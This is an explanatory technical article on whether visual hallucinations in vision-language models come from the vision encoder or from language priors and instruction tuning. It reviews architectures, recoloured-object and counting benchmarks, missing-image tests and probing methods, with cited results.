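# What causes visual hallucination: the vision encoder, or instruction tuning and conversation?

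## How a vision-language model works and what could make it hallucinate

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, extract figures from scanned documents and answer questions about what a camera has recorded. Sometimes a model makes a statement about an image that the image does not support, which is called a visual hallucination.

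Researchers sort hallucinations by what the false statement is about. In an object hallucination, the model reports something that isn't in the image, such as a dog on an empty lawn. In an attribute hallucination, the object is there but the model gives it a wrong property, and in a count hallucination, the model gets the number of objects wrong. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests for these with questions about whether the image contains a seagull, whether it contains a red light, and whether it shows only two people. It also includes questions that the photographs cannot answer, such as the name of a car's owner, so any confident name is a hallucination.

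One explanation for such errors is that the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into numbers, loses detail. The other is that the errors come from the language side: expectations from text, habits from instruction tuning, or how the question was worded.

### From pixels to "yellow"

Suppose someone edits a photograph to make a banana blue, uploads it and asks a model, "What colour is this banana?" The model replies "yellow". Researchers do run this test. Knowing how the model gets from the photograph and question to its answer helps show where the error could have come from.

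*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the design that most of the diagnostic studies analyze. LLaVA consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions. In LLaVA-1.5, it divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 squares and produces one vector, a list of numbers, for each square. This gives 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). A square of 14 by 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel holds only 588 numbers, so lack of room does not force the encoder to drop the blue. If the blue does go missing, CLIP's training is the more likely cause. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that web captions tend to be short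 and noisy, and that the wrong captions usually differ a great deal from the right one. A network can therefore learn to pick the right caption without recording much fine detail.

The projector is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into inputs the language model can use. In LLaVA-1.5 each vector of 1,024 numbers becomes one of 5,120, the size that the language model uses for a word. The 576 results then occupy 576 positions in the language model's input. Those positions are the image tokens, and the words of the question sit alongside them. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same handover in Qwen2.5-VL, a later model from Alibaba: the projected vectors simply join the input as word vectors do. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement in a line:

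p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the image, E is the encoder, P is the projector, and emb(q) is the question's words as vectors. The semicolon joins the two sequences end to end. The language model f then gives a probability for each possible answer a.

Inside the language model, the sequence passes through dozens of layers. In each layer, a process called attention lets each position draw information from earlier positions, so the vector at the end of the question can pick up "banana" and "colour" from the words and, if all goes well, blue from the image tokens. After the top layer, the model converts that last vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The dispute is about why "yellow" scored higher than "blue" in the example.

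Some newer models feed image features into the language model at several layers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that compresses each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one image token. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. IBM's Granite models use a variant of this scheme, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026). In such models, a detail missing from the input layer may still enter at a later layer.

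### Who trains what, and when

The three parts have different training histories. The LLaVA recipe trains the model in roughly the following order. A part is "frozen" during a stage if its internal numbers do not change.

| Stage | Training material | What changes | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretraining | Images with captions | Encoder | – |
| Text pretraining | Large text collections | Language model | – |
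| Text instruction tuning | Written requests and replies | Language model | – |
| Projector alignment | Images with captions | Projector | Encoder and language model |
| Visual instruction tuning | Images with requests and answers | Projector and language model | Encoder |
| Preference or reinforcement training | Ranked or scored answers | Usually the language model | Often the encoder |

The encoder and the language model can be pretrained in either order, since neither depends on the other. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, describes LLaVA's two training stages. In the first, only the projector learns, from captions; in the second, the projector and language model learn together from instructions. The original LLaVA had no preference stage. Its language model, Vicuna, had already been tuned on text conversations, so even in this simple model "instruction tuning"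 can refer to either that earlier stage or the later visual one. Liu and colleagues generated the visual instructions with a text-only version of GPT-4, without access to the pictures.

Under this recipe, training on a question about a banana never updates CLIP. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still follows the recipe, but with a newer encoder, SigLIP 2, which stays frozen in both LLaVA stages.

Lee and colleagues write that developers of large models now generally update the encoder and the language model together. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or an image position), then unfroze everything for roughly two trillion more. Those two trillion tokens included questions about images and, later, some instruction-following data. So by the time the official instruction stage began, with about 1.2 million samples,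 the model had already been trained on many questions and answers. Anyone who attributes an error in such a model to "instruction tuning" therefore has to say which training they mean.

Reinforcement learning came last, after a round in which the model learned from a stronger one. The Qwen3-VL report says one purpose of this training was to "unlearn strong but flawed knowledge priors ingrained during SFT", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the instruction stage. Its examples include objects in counter-intuitive numbers and hard-to-read clocks. The developer's report thus attributes some of the model's bad expectations to tuning rather than text pretraining, but gives no measurement of how many errors tuning had caused.

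Native multimodal pretraining is a more radical departure. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines it as training one model from scratch on mixed images and text. Such a model has no text-only training period in which to learn expectations.

### Where the blue could go missing

If the encoder produces the same vectors for the banana whether the fruit is blue or yellow, no later part of the model can recover the colour. The projector could do similar damage by discarding the colour or by passing it along in a form that the language model cannot use. Either way, the result is a perception failure, an error that occurs because the needed visual detail never reached the language model in usable form.

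Low similarity between image vectors and word vectors is weak evidence that the projector causes hallucination. Jing and colleagues compared LLaVA's projected image vectors with the word vectors of matching captions and found almost no similarity, between 0.03 and 0.06, where 1 means the same direction. They suggest that this misalignment may be one cause of hallucination. But Lee and colleagues measured a similar quantity in a working system with GLM-5.2, a very large language model, and found that it rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. Image vectors that are unlike word vectors at the input may therefore still be usable.

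Even if the blue reaches the language model intact, the model can still answer "yellow" because of a language prior, the answer it would favour from text knowledge alone. Written text calls bananas yellow far more often than blue. This kind of error is a use failure, which occurs even though the needed detail is present inside the language model. Priors are not a defect in themselves, because a model without them would be worse overall and usually worse at judging the colour of bananas. On MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with pictures, Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.2 system scored 42.3% without any images, compared with 56.8% with them and 12.2% for random guessing.

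The training schedule may affect how much a model relies on image tokens. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and Oxford, compares five models that first had different amounts of text-only training, from none to 800 billion tokens. Each then trained on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed text and images. The longer the text-only training, the smaller the share of attention from text positions to image tokens. The paper suggests this may partly explain why strong models make elementary visual errors. That seems plausible, though attention is a rough proxy for how much a model uses the image, and a drop in attention does not directly measure wrong answers.

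Instruction tuning could also cause hallucination. Training examples in which the assistant always gives a short, definite answer could teach a model to name a colour even when it has little evidence for one. Examples in which the assistant accepts whatever the user assumes could teach it to agree. These conversational patterns can shape an answer regardless of what the image shows. A model could learn them from text conversations or from visual ones, and only experiments that vary the tuning data can distinguish between these sources.

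The wording of a question can contribute to hallucination when the model is in use. If the banana in an image is not yellow, "Why is this banana so yellow?" presupposes a wrong answer, whereas "What colour is this banana?" does not. The effect of the presupposition depends on the model's priors and response tendencies, so wording is seldom the only cause.

These routes can produce the same wrong answer, so the answer alone isn't enough to distinguish a perception failure from a use failure. If the encoder loses the colour, the language model still has to answer, and its prior supplies "yellow". The reply is also "yellow" if the colour reaches the language model but the prior outweighs it.

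### What "causes more" could mean

The vision encoder is a component of the model and instruction tuning is a stage of its training, so they are not mutually exclusive causes of hallucination. Both can contribute to the same error, and instruction tuning may itself have made the encoder worse.

Lee and colleagues found an example of this, though it concerns reasoning rather than hallucination. They trained only the projector between a frozen vision encoder and a frozen language model, using answers whose reasoning sections were empty. The trained projector suppressed the language model's usual step-by-step reasoning, so tuning had introduced a conversational habit on the vision side. Conversely, a frozen language model's associations with bananas come from training that preceded any images. Evidence that a fault lies in the language model therefore does not establish that instruction tuning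 put it there, or vice versa.

"More" is also ambiguous, and its three meanings can rank causes differently. It can mean that a cause contributes to a larger share of the errors, that changing it alone changes the error count more, or that fixing it brings a larger practical gain.

Suppose a model gets 100 questions about recoloured fruit wrong, and we can list every cause that would have been enough to produce each error. In 30 cases the encoder lost the colour, but a habit, learned in tuning, of naming the fruit's usual colour would have produced the same mistake. In another 30 the encoder lost the colour, but leading wording would have produced the same mistake. The habit is the only cause of 25 of the remaining errors, and the wording is the only cause of the other 15.

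The encoder then contributes to 60 errors, more than any other cause. Yet a perfect encoder would remove none of them, because each has a second sufficient cause. Removing the habit alone would eliminate 25. Now suppose that only retraining can remove the habit, and that retraining makes 15 previously correct answers wrong, while a neutral question template makes none wrong.

| Cause | Errors in which it is at work | Errors that vanish if it alone goes | Net gain from the available fix |
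|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder loss | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned habit | 55 | 25 | 10 |
| Leading wording | 45 | 15 | 15 |

The first column adds up to more than 100 because many errors have two causes. A different cause ranks first in each column, and all three answers are correct. The encoder's zero holds only until the neutral template is in place, after which a perfect encoder would remove 30 errors.

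Real studies usually measure only one of these quantities. Jing and colleagues gave LLaVA's language model a correct written list of what the image contained instead of the image itself, which estimates the gain from perfect visual input. For yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, in the test's easiest setting, the larger LLaVA's accuracy rose from 91.33% to 99.67%, and the team concluded that the encoder or projector was the main source of error. But the list makes these questions very easy, because the model can answer largely by looking for the object's name in it. For other kinds of question, the result depended on the size of the model. The larger LLaVA's accuracy rose from 55.99% to 75.41% on attributes, such as the banana's colour, and from 56.40% to 84.30% on relations between objects. The smaller LLaVA's accuracy rose only from 64.67% to 68.29% on attributes and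 fell from 67.57% to 63.2% on relations.

The mix of errors in a test can also change which cause ranks highest. He et al. found that better language models reduced errors about objects that usually appear together, whereas stronger encoders and higher resolution reduced confusion between look-alikes. A test with many look-alikes will therefore tend to make the encoder seem like the main cause.

### Looking inside the model

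Three techniques come up repeatedly in the search for causes.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. To build one for the banana's colour, a researcher collects the vectors for many photographs of known colour, trains the classifier to predict the colour, and tests it on new photographs. High accuracy means that the colour is available at that point in the model, but not that the model uses it. Jing and colleagues placed probes before and after LLaVA's projector to classify ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, accuracy fell only from 71.97% before the projector to 70.83% after it, so the projector preserves most of the information about what kind of thing a picture shows. Testing whether it also preserves a colour that is unusual for that kind of thing would require a separate probe.

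The logit lens takes the step that normally turns the top layer's vector into word scores and applies it to a vector from a middle layer. If "blue" leads halfway up and "yellow" overtakes it near the top, that points to a use failure. However, the lens treats every layer as if it already used the top layer's coding, so the language model's word priors bias its results, which is a problem when studying those priors. When Lee and colleagues examined a photograph of a dog on grass in GLM-5.2, the logit lens gave "dog" for the dog's part of the image only from the middle layers on. A modified lens that allows for what the remaining layers will do gave "dog" from layer 12 of 78.

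Activation patching goes further by changing the model's internal vectors. A researcher runs the model on two photographs, such as one of a blue banana whose colour it names correctly and one of a yellow banana, then copies some of the vectors from the blue run into the yellow run. If the answer changes to "blue", those vectors carry the colour in a form that later layers use. If the answer stays the same, the result is less conclusive, because other positions may still carry enough information about the yellow to preserve the original answer.

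## Testing a model with recoloured objects and missing images

Probes, the logit lens and activation patching all require a model's internal vectors, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't release. The blue banana test needs only photographs, questions and answers, so outsiders can run it on commercial models. The test works because the picture and the language prior lead to different answers. With an ordinary yellow banana, a correct "yellow" could come from either.

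### How to run the colour test

1. Choose objects that have one typical colour, such as bananas and strawberries.
2. Recolour each object in a photograph. Change the hue, keep the shading and texture, and pick a colour that nobody would confuse with the old one.
3. Show the edited photographs to people, and drop any photograph whose new colour they can't agree on.
4. Ask the model "What colour is this banana?" about the original and the edited photograph, in separate conversations so that the first answer cannot influence the second.
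5. Sort the answers about the edited photographs. "Blue" is correct, "yellow" is a prior-following error, and anything else, including a refusal, counts as other.

The main result is the prior-following error rate. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, define it as a share of all scored answers, leaving out requests that failed for technical reasons:

prior-following error rate = prior-following answers / (correct + prior-following + other answers)

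Suppose a model answers questions about 200 recoloured images. It gets 130 right, names the typical colour for 54 and gives another wrong answer for 16. Its prior-following error rate is 27% (54/200), and 77% of its errors (54/70) follow the prior. A second model gets 180 right, names the typical colour for 18 and gives another wrong answer for 2. Its prior-following error rate is 9%, but 90% of its errors follow the prior. Judged by the share of errors alone, the second model would seem more prone to following priors, although it makes a third as many of these mistakes.

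Some wrong answers match the prior by chance. If the first model's 70 wrong answers were spread evenly over ten wrong colours, 7 would name the typical colour, far fewer than the 54 that did. This comparison requires an open question. If a model is shown a blue banana and asked "Is this banana yellow?", the only possible wrong answer is "yes", so every error counts as prior-following.

### What the controls rule out

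Several things besides a strong prior could explain a high rate. Each control below rules out one of them if the model gives the answer in the middle column.

| Control | Answer | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | "Yellow" | The model can't recognize the object or doesn't understand the question |
| Blank image or no image, asking for the usual colour | "Yellow" | The model lacks the prior that the researcher assumed |
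| Plain patch of the new colour | "Blue" | The model cannot register or name this shade at all |
| Unfamiliar object in the new colour | "Blue" | The model has general trouble naming the colour of an object in a scene |
| Reworded questions about the edited photograph | "Yellow" each time | The error comes from a quirk of one phrasing |
| "In this image" and "usually", with the edited photograph | "Blue" and "yellow" | The model confuses questions about the picture with questions about bananas in general |

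The plain patch is easy to overinterpret because it fills the whole image, whereas the banana might cover a twentieth of it. An unfamiliar object of the same size as the banana, in the same place and under the same light, makes a fairer comparison.

Even that comparison can't show whether the familiar shape matters in the encoder or in the language model. CLIP learned from captioned photographs, and most photographed bananas are yellow. The encoder could therefore have associated the shape with the colour, and might record the blue of a banana less accurately than the blue of an odd-looking vase. Suppose that, in the invented batch, the first model correctly names the colour of the unfamiliar object in 50 of the 54 cases where it had followed the prior. It is then fairly safe to say that the familiar shape matters in those 50 cases, but not which component it affects.

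### Recoloured strawberries

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built a set of such images called Visual CounterFact. They started with objects whose typical colours people had already listed, then used GPT-4o to estimate typical colours for more objects. They searched the web for a photograph of each object on a white background, and GPT-4o scored the candidates for colour, realism and whether they showed the right object.

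To choose a false colour, the researchers had LLaVA-Next generate likely colours for the object. They then picked from the five least likely common colours, avoiding close pairs such as red and orange. They outlined the object with a segmentation program and changed the hue inside the outline, producing 575 pairs of original and recoloured images. A companion set of 877 pairs reverses the relative sizes of objects, for instance by making a fly bigger than a strawberry.

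Three models of about 7 billion parameters answered two questions, "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The correct answer to the second question is the typical colour, even when the picture shows a different one.

| Model | "This", original | "This", recoloured | "Most", original | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
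| LLaVA-Next | 82.09 | 81.74 | 84.17 | 37.91 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.22 | 83.65 | 87.13 | 47.48 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.78 | 82.61 | 84.52 | 43.30 |

The second column is less than five points lower than the first for every model, so language priors did not simply dominate vision. The remaining errors mostly involved neighbouring shades, such as gold and orange. Scores dropped sharply only in the last column, where the models often named the colour in the picture although the question was about strawberries in general. So in this test the image overrode the prior more often than it should have. Golovanevsky and colleagues also found, in a layer-by-layer analysis, that the typical colour could rank above the pictured colour partway through the model before the order reversed.

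They describe the models as distracted by the image. But people who attach a photograph to a question generally want an answer about the photograph, so a model could also have learned to treat every question that way. These results don't distinguish such a conversational pattern from a general preference for visual evidence.

The test is also easy for the vision encoder. Recolouring a strawberry changes every grid square it covers, and the white background leaves little else to encode. The "this" scores show that a usable colour signal reached the language model in most cases, but not that a smaller or more intricate detail would reach it.

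### Five-legged pumas

Counting tests give almost the opposite result. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) edited images to give familiar things the wrong number of parts, such as a puma with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes, or a chessboard with a piece missing. Their 1,392 images also include optical illusions and grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern. People reviewed the generated images and rejected debatable ones. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

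Five commercial models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unmodified images correctly. Their accuracy on the test set averaged 17.05%, while 75.70% of answers matched the expected wrong answer and 7.25% were wrong in other ways. Accuracy was 2.12% for animals with an extra leg.

The 17.05% average somewhat overstates how well the models did. One of its seven components, optical illusions, uses yes-or-no questions, and the models scored 50.87% on it, about what guessing would achieve. The other six average about 11%.

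Poor image quality doesn't explain the result. When 78 volunteers counted legs in the animal pictures, those who saw each picture for two seconds were correct on 93.75% of the altered animals, and those who saw it for a fifth of a second were correct on 50%. The wording of the prompt also explains little. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image raised their average accuracy by 1.87 percentage points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70.

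Vo and colleagues later added two more models from 2025. Grok-4 scored 17.71% and GPT-5 scored 30.72%. GPT-5's improvement was very uneven, with 84.72% on chess pieces but 4.76% on animal legs. A newer model's average score is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular kind of count.

Models that can see a blue strawberry still miss a fifth leg, probably in part because counting requires them to find each leg and keep it separate from the others, which naming a colour does not. Context may matter too. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, or cropped the animals to their legs, average accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%. When they printed the subject's name at the top of the image, accuracy fell by 4.49 points. Both changes affect how easily a model can recognize the familiar subject, and Visual CounterFact's white backgrounds had already removed much of that context.

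Language priors don't easily explain the grid results. Vo and colleagues invented these patterns, so no text could have taught a model how many dots belong in a particular cell. Yet 43.45% of answers matched the number expected from the surrounding cells. A model can evidently form an expectation from the image itself and follow it. The prior-following error rate counts errors from such expectations together with errors from those learned from text.

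Training a model to locate what it counts appears to help. Three models trained to point at objects by giving their coordinates averaged 56.35% on the animals, and one of them, Moondream, reached 74.36% with only 2 billion parameters. Asking the commercial models to locate each leg before counting raised their average by 0.67 points. This suggests that changing the training helps more than changing the prompt, although the pointing models also differ from the commercial ones in other ways.

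### How much of the error follows the prior?

Sun, Tu and colleagues introduced PriVE-Bench, a benchmark that covers missing object parts, counts, fashion logos, common objects and brain scans. In the scans, they replaced the tumour region with the same region from a different type of MRI. They tested eight models, again from 2025, on 1,469 altered images.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, where 51.3% of its answers followed the prior and 2.0% were other errors. Across the eight models, the share of answers that followed the prior ranged from 51.0% to 68.6%, and the share of other errors from 0.9% to 8.4%.

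The design of the test accounts for some of that split, so it is less decisive than it looks. The benchmark uses yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions. The multiple-choice questions make the model choose between the correct answer and the one the prior suggests, and the yes-or-no questions also leave little room for a third answer. In both formats, a model that guesses will make many "prior-following" errors and hardly any others. The open questions are better evidence because a model can answer them with a wrong count that isn't the usual one.

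The prompts also mention the usual fact before asking about the picture, which is why Sun and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test. The rates apply to models that have just been reminded of the prior, and would probably be lower with neutral questions. No model exceeded 83.7% on the original images, so some of the failures on altered ones are not caused by a conflict between image and prior.

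A more informative test in the study gives the models a cropped or magnified view of the altered region. If a model follows the prior because the detail is too small to make out, magnification should help. It did for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy rose by 11.8 points with a zoomed panel. For the six open models, the better of the two views changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. Some of Claude's errors therefore seem to come from not seeing the detail clearly. The open models may have had enough detail and failed to use it, or they may be bad at combining an image with a close-up.

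### Asking about an image that isn't there

Removing the image shows how a model answers from the question alone. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) credits Asadi and colleagues (2026) with introducing the term "mirage" for confident, often correct answers to questions about an absent image. A model asked "What colour is this banana?" without a photograph should reply that there is no photograph. A model that replies "yellow" has a prior about bananas, but it also tends to answer when it should object, and that tendency is a conversational pattern.

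The wording of a question can affect that tendency. Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. For some questions, the tested model answered one phrasing as though it had the image but replied to another that the image was missing.

Their larger aim was to find out whether models also ignore images they do receive. They asked each model the same question with and without its image and compared the replies. If the answer was the same and the wording very similar, they labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like". If the model had said it couldn't tell without the image, they labelled the reply "non-mirage-like". They excluded cases where the model had answered without the image but the two replies differed.

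These labels are a rough guide at best. A model that uses an image of an ordinary yellow banana will answer "yellow", but so will a model with no image, so the procedure would label the first model's answer as mirage-like. Recoloured images would avoid this problem, since a model that answers "blue" with the image and "yellow" without it has clearly used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues used existing question sets, mostly medical, in which the right answer may well match the prior.

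They then trained probes to recover the labels from the models' internal vectors while the image was present. On questions about radiology images, probes that compared two matched replies were 97.4% accurate for Ovis2.5-2B and 96.0% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. Probes that examined one reply at a time were 75% and 72% accurate. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, the accuracy of the probes that compared replies dropped to 71.0% and 76.2%.

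No such signal appeared in the vision encoder or the projector, but this does not rule out either as a cause of hallucination. The two replies in a matched pair concern the same image, and an encoder that never receives the question produces the same vectors for both. A probe on the encoder therefore could not have told the replies apart, however good or bad the encoder was.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two forms, based on the differences between question sets. In the first, which they call textual bias, the model works out a likely answer from the question without using visual content. In the second, which they call a spurious image, the model forms internal vectors like those a real image might have produced, then answers from them. The probes worked best on the radiology questions, which are short and contain few clues to the answer, so spurious images would be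 most likely there.

If the two forms exist, they need different remedies. Rewriting questions that give away their own answers would reduce textual bias but wouldn't affect spurious images. The authors call the distinction a hypothesis and haven't tested it by changing the internal vectors to see whether the answers change. The missing-image test shows only that some correct answers on visual benchmarks required no vision. Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.2 system, for example, scored far above chance on MMMU-Pro without images.

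### The same wrong answer from different causes

A perception failure and a use failure can both end in "yellow", and a simple calculation shows how alike they can look. Treat the model as if it combined its prior with the visual evidence by multiplying odds:

odds of "yellow" against "blue" = prior odds for yellow ÷ strength of the visual evidence for blue

If one model's prior favours yellow by 100 to 1 and the image favours blue by 50 to 1, the combined odds are 2 to 1 for yellow. The odds are the same if another model's prior favours yellow by only 3 to 1 and the image favours blue by 1.5 to 1. Both models answer yellow with the same confidence, but the first has a very strong prior that outweighs clear visual evidence, while the second has an ordinary prior and weak visual evidence. A better encoder would help the second model far more. Real models may not combine evidence this neatly,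 but either a strong prior or weak visual evidence could still produce the same answer.

One approach is to weaken the model's prior and see which answers replace the errors that followed it. These should be correct answers if the visual signal was good, and other wrong answers if it was poor. Vo and colleagues report enough figures to try this. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

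| Models and condition | Correct (%) | Prior-following (%) | Other wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, all tasks, full image | 17.05 | 75.70 | 7.25 |
| Five models, all tasks, background removed | 38.14 | 35.12 | 26.74 |
| GPT-4.1, animal legs, plain question | 9.52 | 79.67 | 10.81 |
| GPT-4.1, animal legs, examples and a hint | 60.81 | 30.40 | 8.79 |
| o4-mini, animal legs, plain question | 0.18 | 97.25 | 2.57 |
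| o4-mini, animal legs, examples and a hint | 8.30 | 13.04 | 78.66 |

Removing the background cut the share of answers that followed the prior by about 41 percentage points. About half of those answers became correct, and the rest became different mistakes. So the model would have miscounted in many of these cases even without the prior, and the 75.70% figure overstates how many errors removing the prior would fix.

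For animal legs, the prompt included two labelled examples, one normal animal and one with five legs, and a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. o4-mini then almost stopped giving the usual number, but it still hardly ever gave the right one. GPT-4.1 improved a great deal, though some of its gain may have come from guessing "five", since the hint ruled out the usual number and one example had five legs. Even so, the two models, which had both mostly followed the prior, turned out to have quite different problems.

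Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, reach a similar conclusion with optical illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two identical circles look different in size because of the circles around them. They altered such images so that the two central circles really do differ, and made control versions without the surrounding circles. A model scored only if it correctly answered both a question and its opposite, such as whether the central circles are the same size and whether they are different sizes.

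GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones, a drop of 87.27 points. Without the surrounding circles or their equivalents, the same change lowered its score by 44.31 points. The team divides the first drop by the second, which gives GPT-5 a ratio of 1.97. They interpret ratios well above 1 as memory overriding vision. Claude Opus 4.1 had a ratio of 1.01, which they interpret as competition between memory and vision. The Qwen models all had ratios below 1, which they attribute to weak visual processing.

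The control scores support the claim that causes vary between models, but the ratio is an imprecise way to assign a cause to each model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the second-lowest ratio, 0.13, partly because it scored only 22.41% on the original illusions and so had little room to fall. In the wider experiment, it also gave the same reply to opposite questions in nearly half of all pairs. A model that answers "no" to both "same?" and "different?" is failing to handle the question, so its score is little evidence of how well it perceives the image.

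Instructing GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge raised its accuracy on the altered size illusions by 63.97 points but lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84.30 points. Sun and colleagues take the rise as a sign of visual ability that memory had suppressed. But a model that switched from nearly always answering "same" to mostly answering "different" would show both changes without comparing the circles any better. Tests of a fix for prior-following errors therefore need to include unaltered images as well.

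Vo and colleagues also tested whether the vision encoder of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, captures the number of legs. A probe on the encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy, but the full model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged ones. This small model therefore fails to use information that its encoder captures. A language prior explains only part of the failure, because the model also did poorly with four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number. It was right 65.52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 99.42% for a probe on the encoder.

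## Checking whether the vision encoder captured the detail

Other researchers have tested encoders separately from their language models, as Vo and colleagues did, and they disagree about how much detail encoders lose. Much of the disagreement arises because they looked for different details and tried to read them in different ways.

### How to probe an encoder

A researcher can test whether an encoder records the colour of a blue banana by training a colour probe on the encoder's vectors. Four steps can make the result easier to interpret.

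1. Freeze the encoder, so that training the probe cannot change the vectors under test.
2. Test the probe on objects that it did not see in training.
3. Repeat the training with the colour labels shuffled among the photographs.
4. Ask the full model about the same test photographs, with the same possible answers, and compare the scores.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies the encoder's vector h by a table of learned weights W, adds an offset b for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest total:

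predicted answer = the answer with the largest value in Wh + b

Holding out objects prevents the probe from succeeding by recognizing photographs. If one copy of a banana photograph is in the training set and a nearly identical copy is in the test set, the probe can score well without learning anything general about colour. For this reason, when Zhang (2026) trained probes to tell blurred images from clean ones for *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, both versions of each image were kept on the same side of the train-test split.

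Training a linear probe on shuffled labels gives a baseline. A probe on a vector of 1,024 numbers has enough parameters to fit random labels on a few hundred training photographs, but it should do no better than chance on new photographs. If it does better, either information is leaking between the two sets or some answers are much more common than others. For example, if 70% of the fruit is yellow, a probe that always predicts "yellow" scores 70%.

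Neither control catches every shortcut. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) probed models on simple diagrams of coloured shapes ("nodes") joined by arrows. In pilot runs, some probes predicted the colour of node A almost perfectly by outputting whatever colour was in their patch of the image, without identifying the node. The researchers then added an equal number of diagrams that had no node A, with "absent" as the correct label. This removed the shortcut because the probe now had to detect whether node A was present as well as its colour.

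The researcher also has to choose which vectors to probe. CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole picture and one vector for each grid square. LLaVA's language model receives only the grid vectors, so a probe on the summary vector can miss details that the language model receives.

### What the probe and the model can show together

Each test image has one of four outcomes.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
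|---|---|---|
| Probe right | The encoder captured the detail, and the model may have used it | The projector lost the detail, or the language model failed to use it |
| Probe wrong | The probe is too weak, or the model guessed or followed a helpful prior | The encoder may have lost the detail, or the probe may be too weak to find it |

When the probe on the vision encoder is right but the model's answer is wrong, a second probe on the projector's output helps show whether the projector lost the detail or the language model failed to use it. If the second probe is also right, the latter becomes much more likely.

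Guessing makes these outcomes unreliable for single images. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the test has 200 images. The probe and model are both right on 80, only the probe is right on 80, only the model is right on 20, and both are wrong on 20. The probe's accuracy is 80% and the model's is 50%. If the probe can read the detail in a share k of the images and guesses on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.8, so k = 0.6. It read the detail in 120 images and guessed on 80, getting 40 of those right by luck. A quarter of its correct answers are therefore not evidence about the encoder, and luck alone can explain the 20 images that only the model got right. The overall gap of 30 points is much better evidence than the result on any one image.

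### Encoders that do better than their models

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with direct readouts of their encoders on six tasks that depend heavily on vision, including estimating depth and finding the same point in two images. In the point-matching task, the models had to choose which of four points corresponds to a reference point. The models did much worse than the readouts of their own encoders, often performing near chance.

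*Hidden in plain sight* used prompt tuning to test whether poorly worded questions explained the gap. This meant training one, five or ten extra input vectors to make the model answer better. According to the project page, this helped a little, and the benefit levelled off after one to five vectors. Probes at later stages of the models scored about as well as the encoder readouts, and retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or projector. The models' choices among the options also partly reflected what they would answer without an image.

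The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because a direct readout does only one task, whereas the full model has to understand the question, find the labelled points and return the right letter. Those extra steps could account for some of the gap. But the language model handles them, so the result is still evidence against blaming the encoder for these errors. It's less clear how far the result applies to hallucination, since matching points between two images is quite different from deciding whether a photograph contains a dog.

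Oh and Hwang (2025) studied false objects directly in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, using OHD-Caps, a test in which a system has to choose the only caption without a hallucination for each image. Liu, Ji and colleagues built the test in 2024, found that CLIP chose correctly only 10–20% of the time, and concluded that its vision encoder had too little capacity.

CLIP chooses captions with a CLIPScore, the similarity between the image's summary vector and a vector that CLIP's text encoder produces for the caption. Oh and Hwang suspected that the score was hiding what the image vector contained. They used a parser to find the caption's nouns, scored each one separately against the image, and averaged the results with the score for the whole caption:

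F-CLIPScore = (score of caption + sum of scores of its N nouns) / (N + 1)

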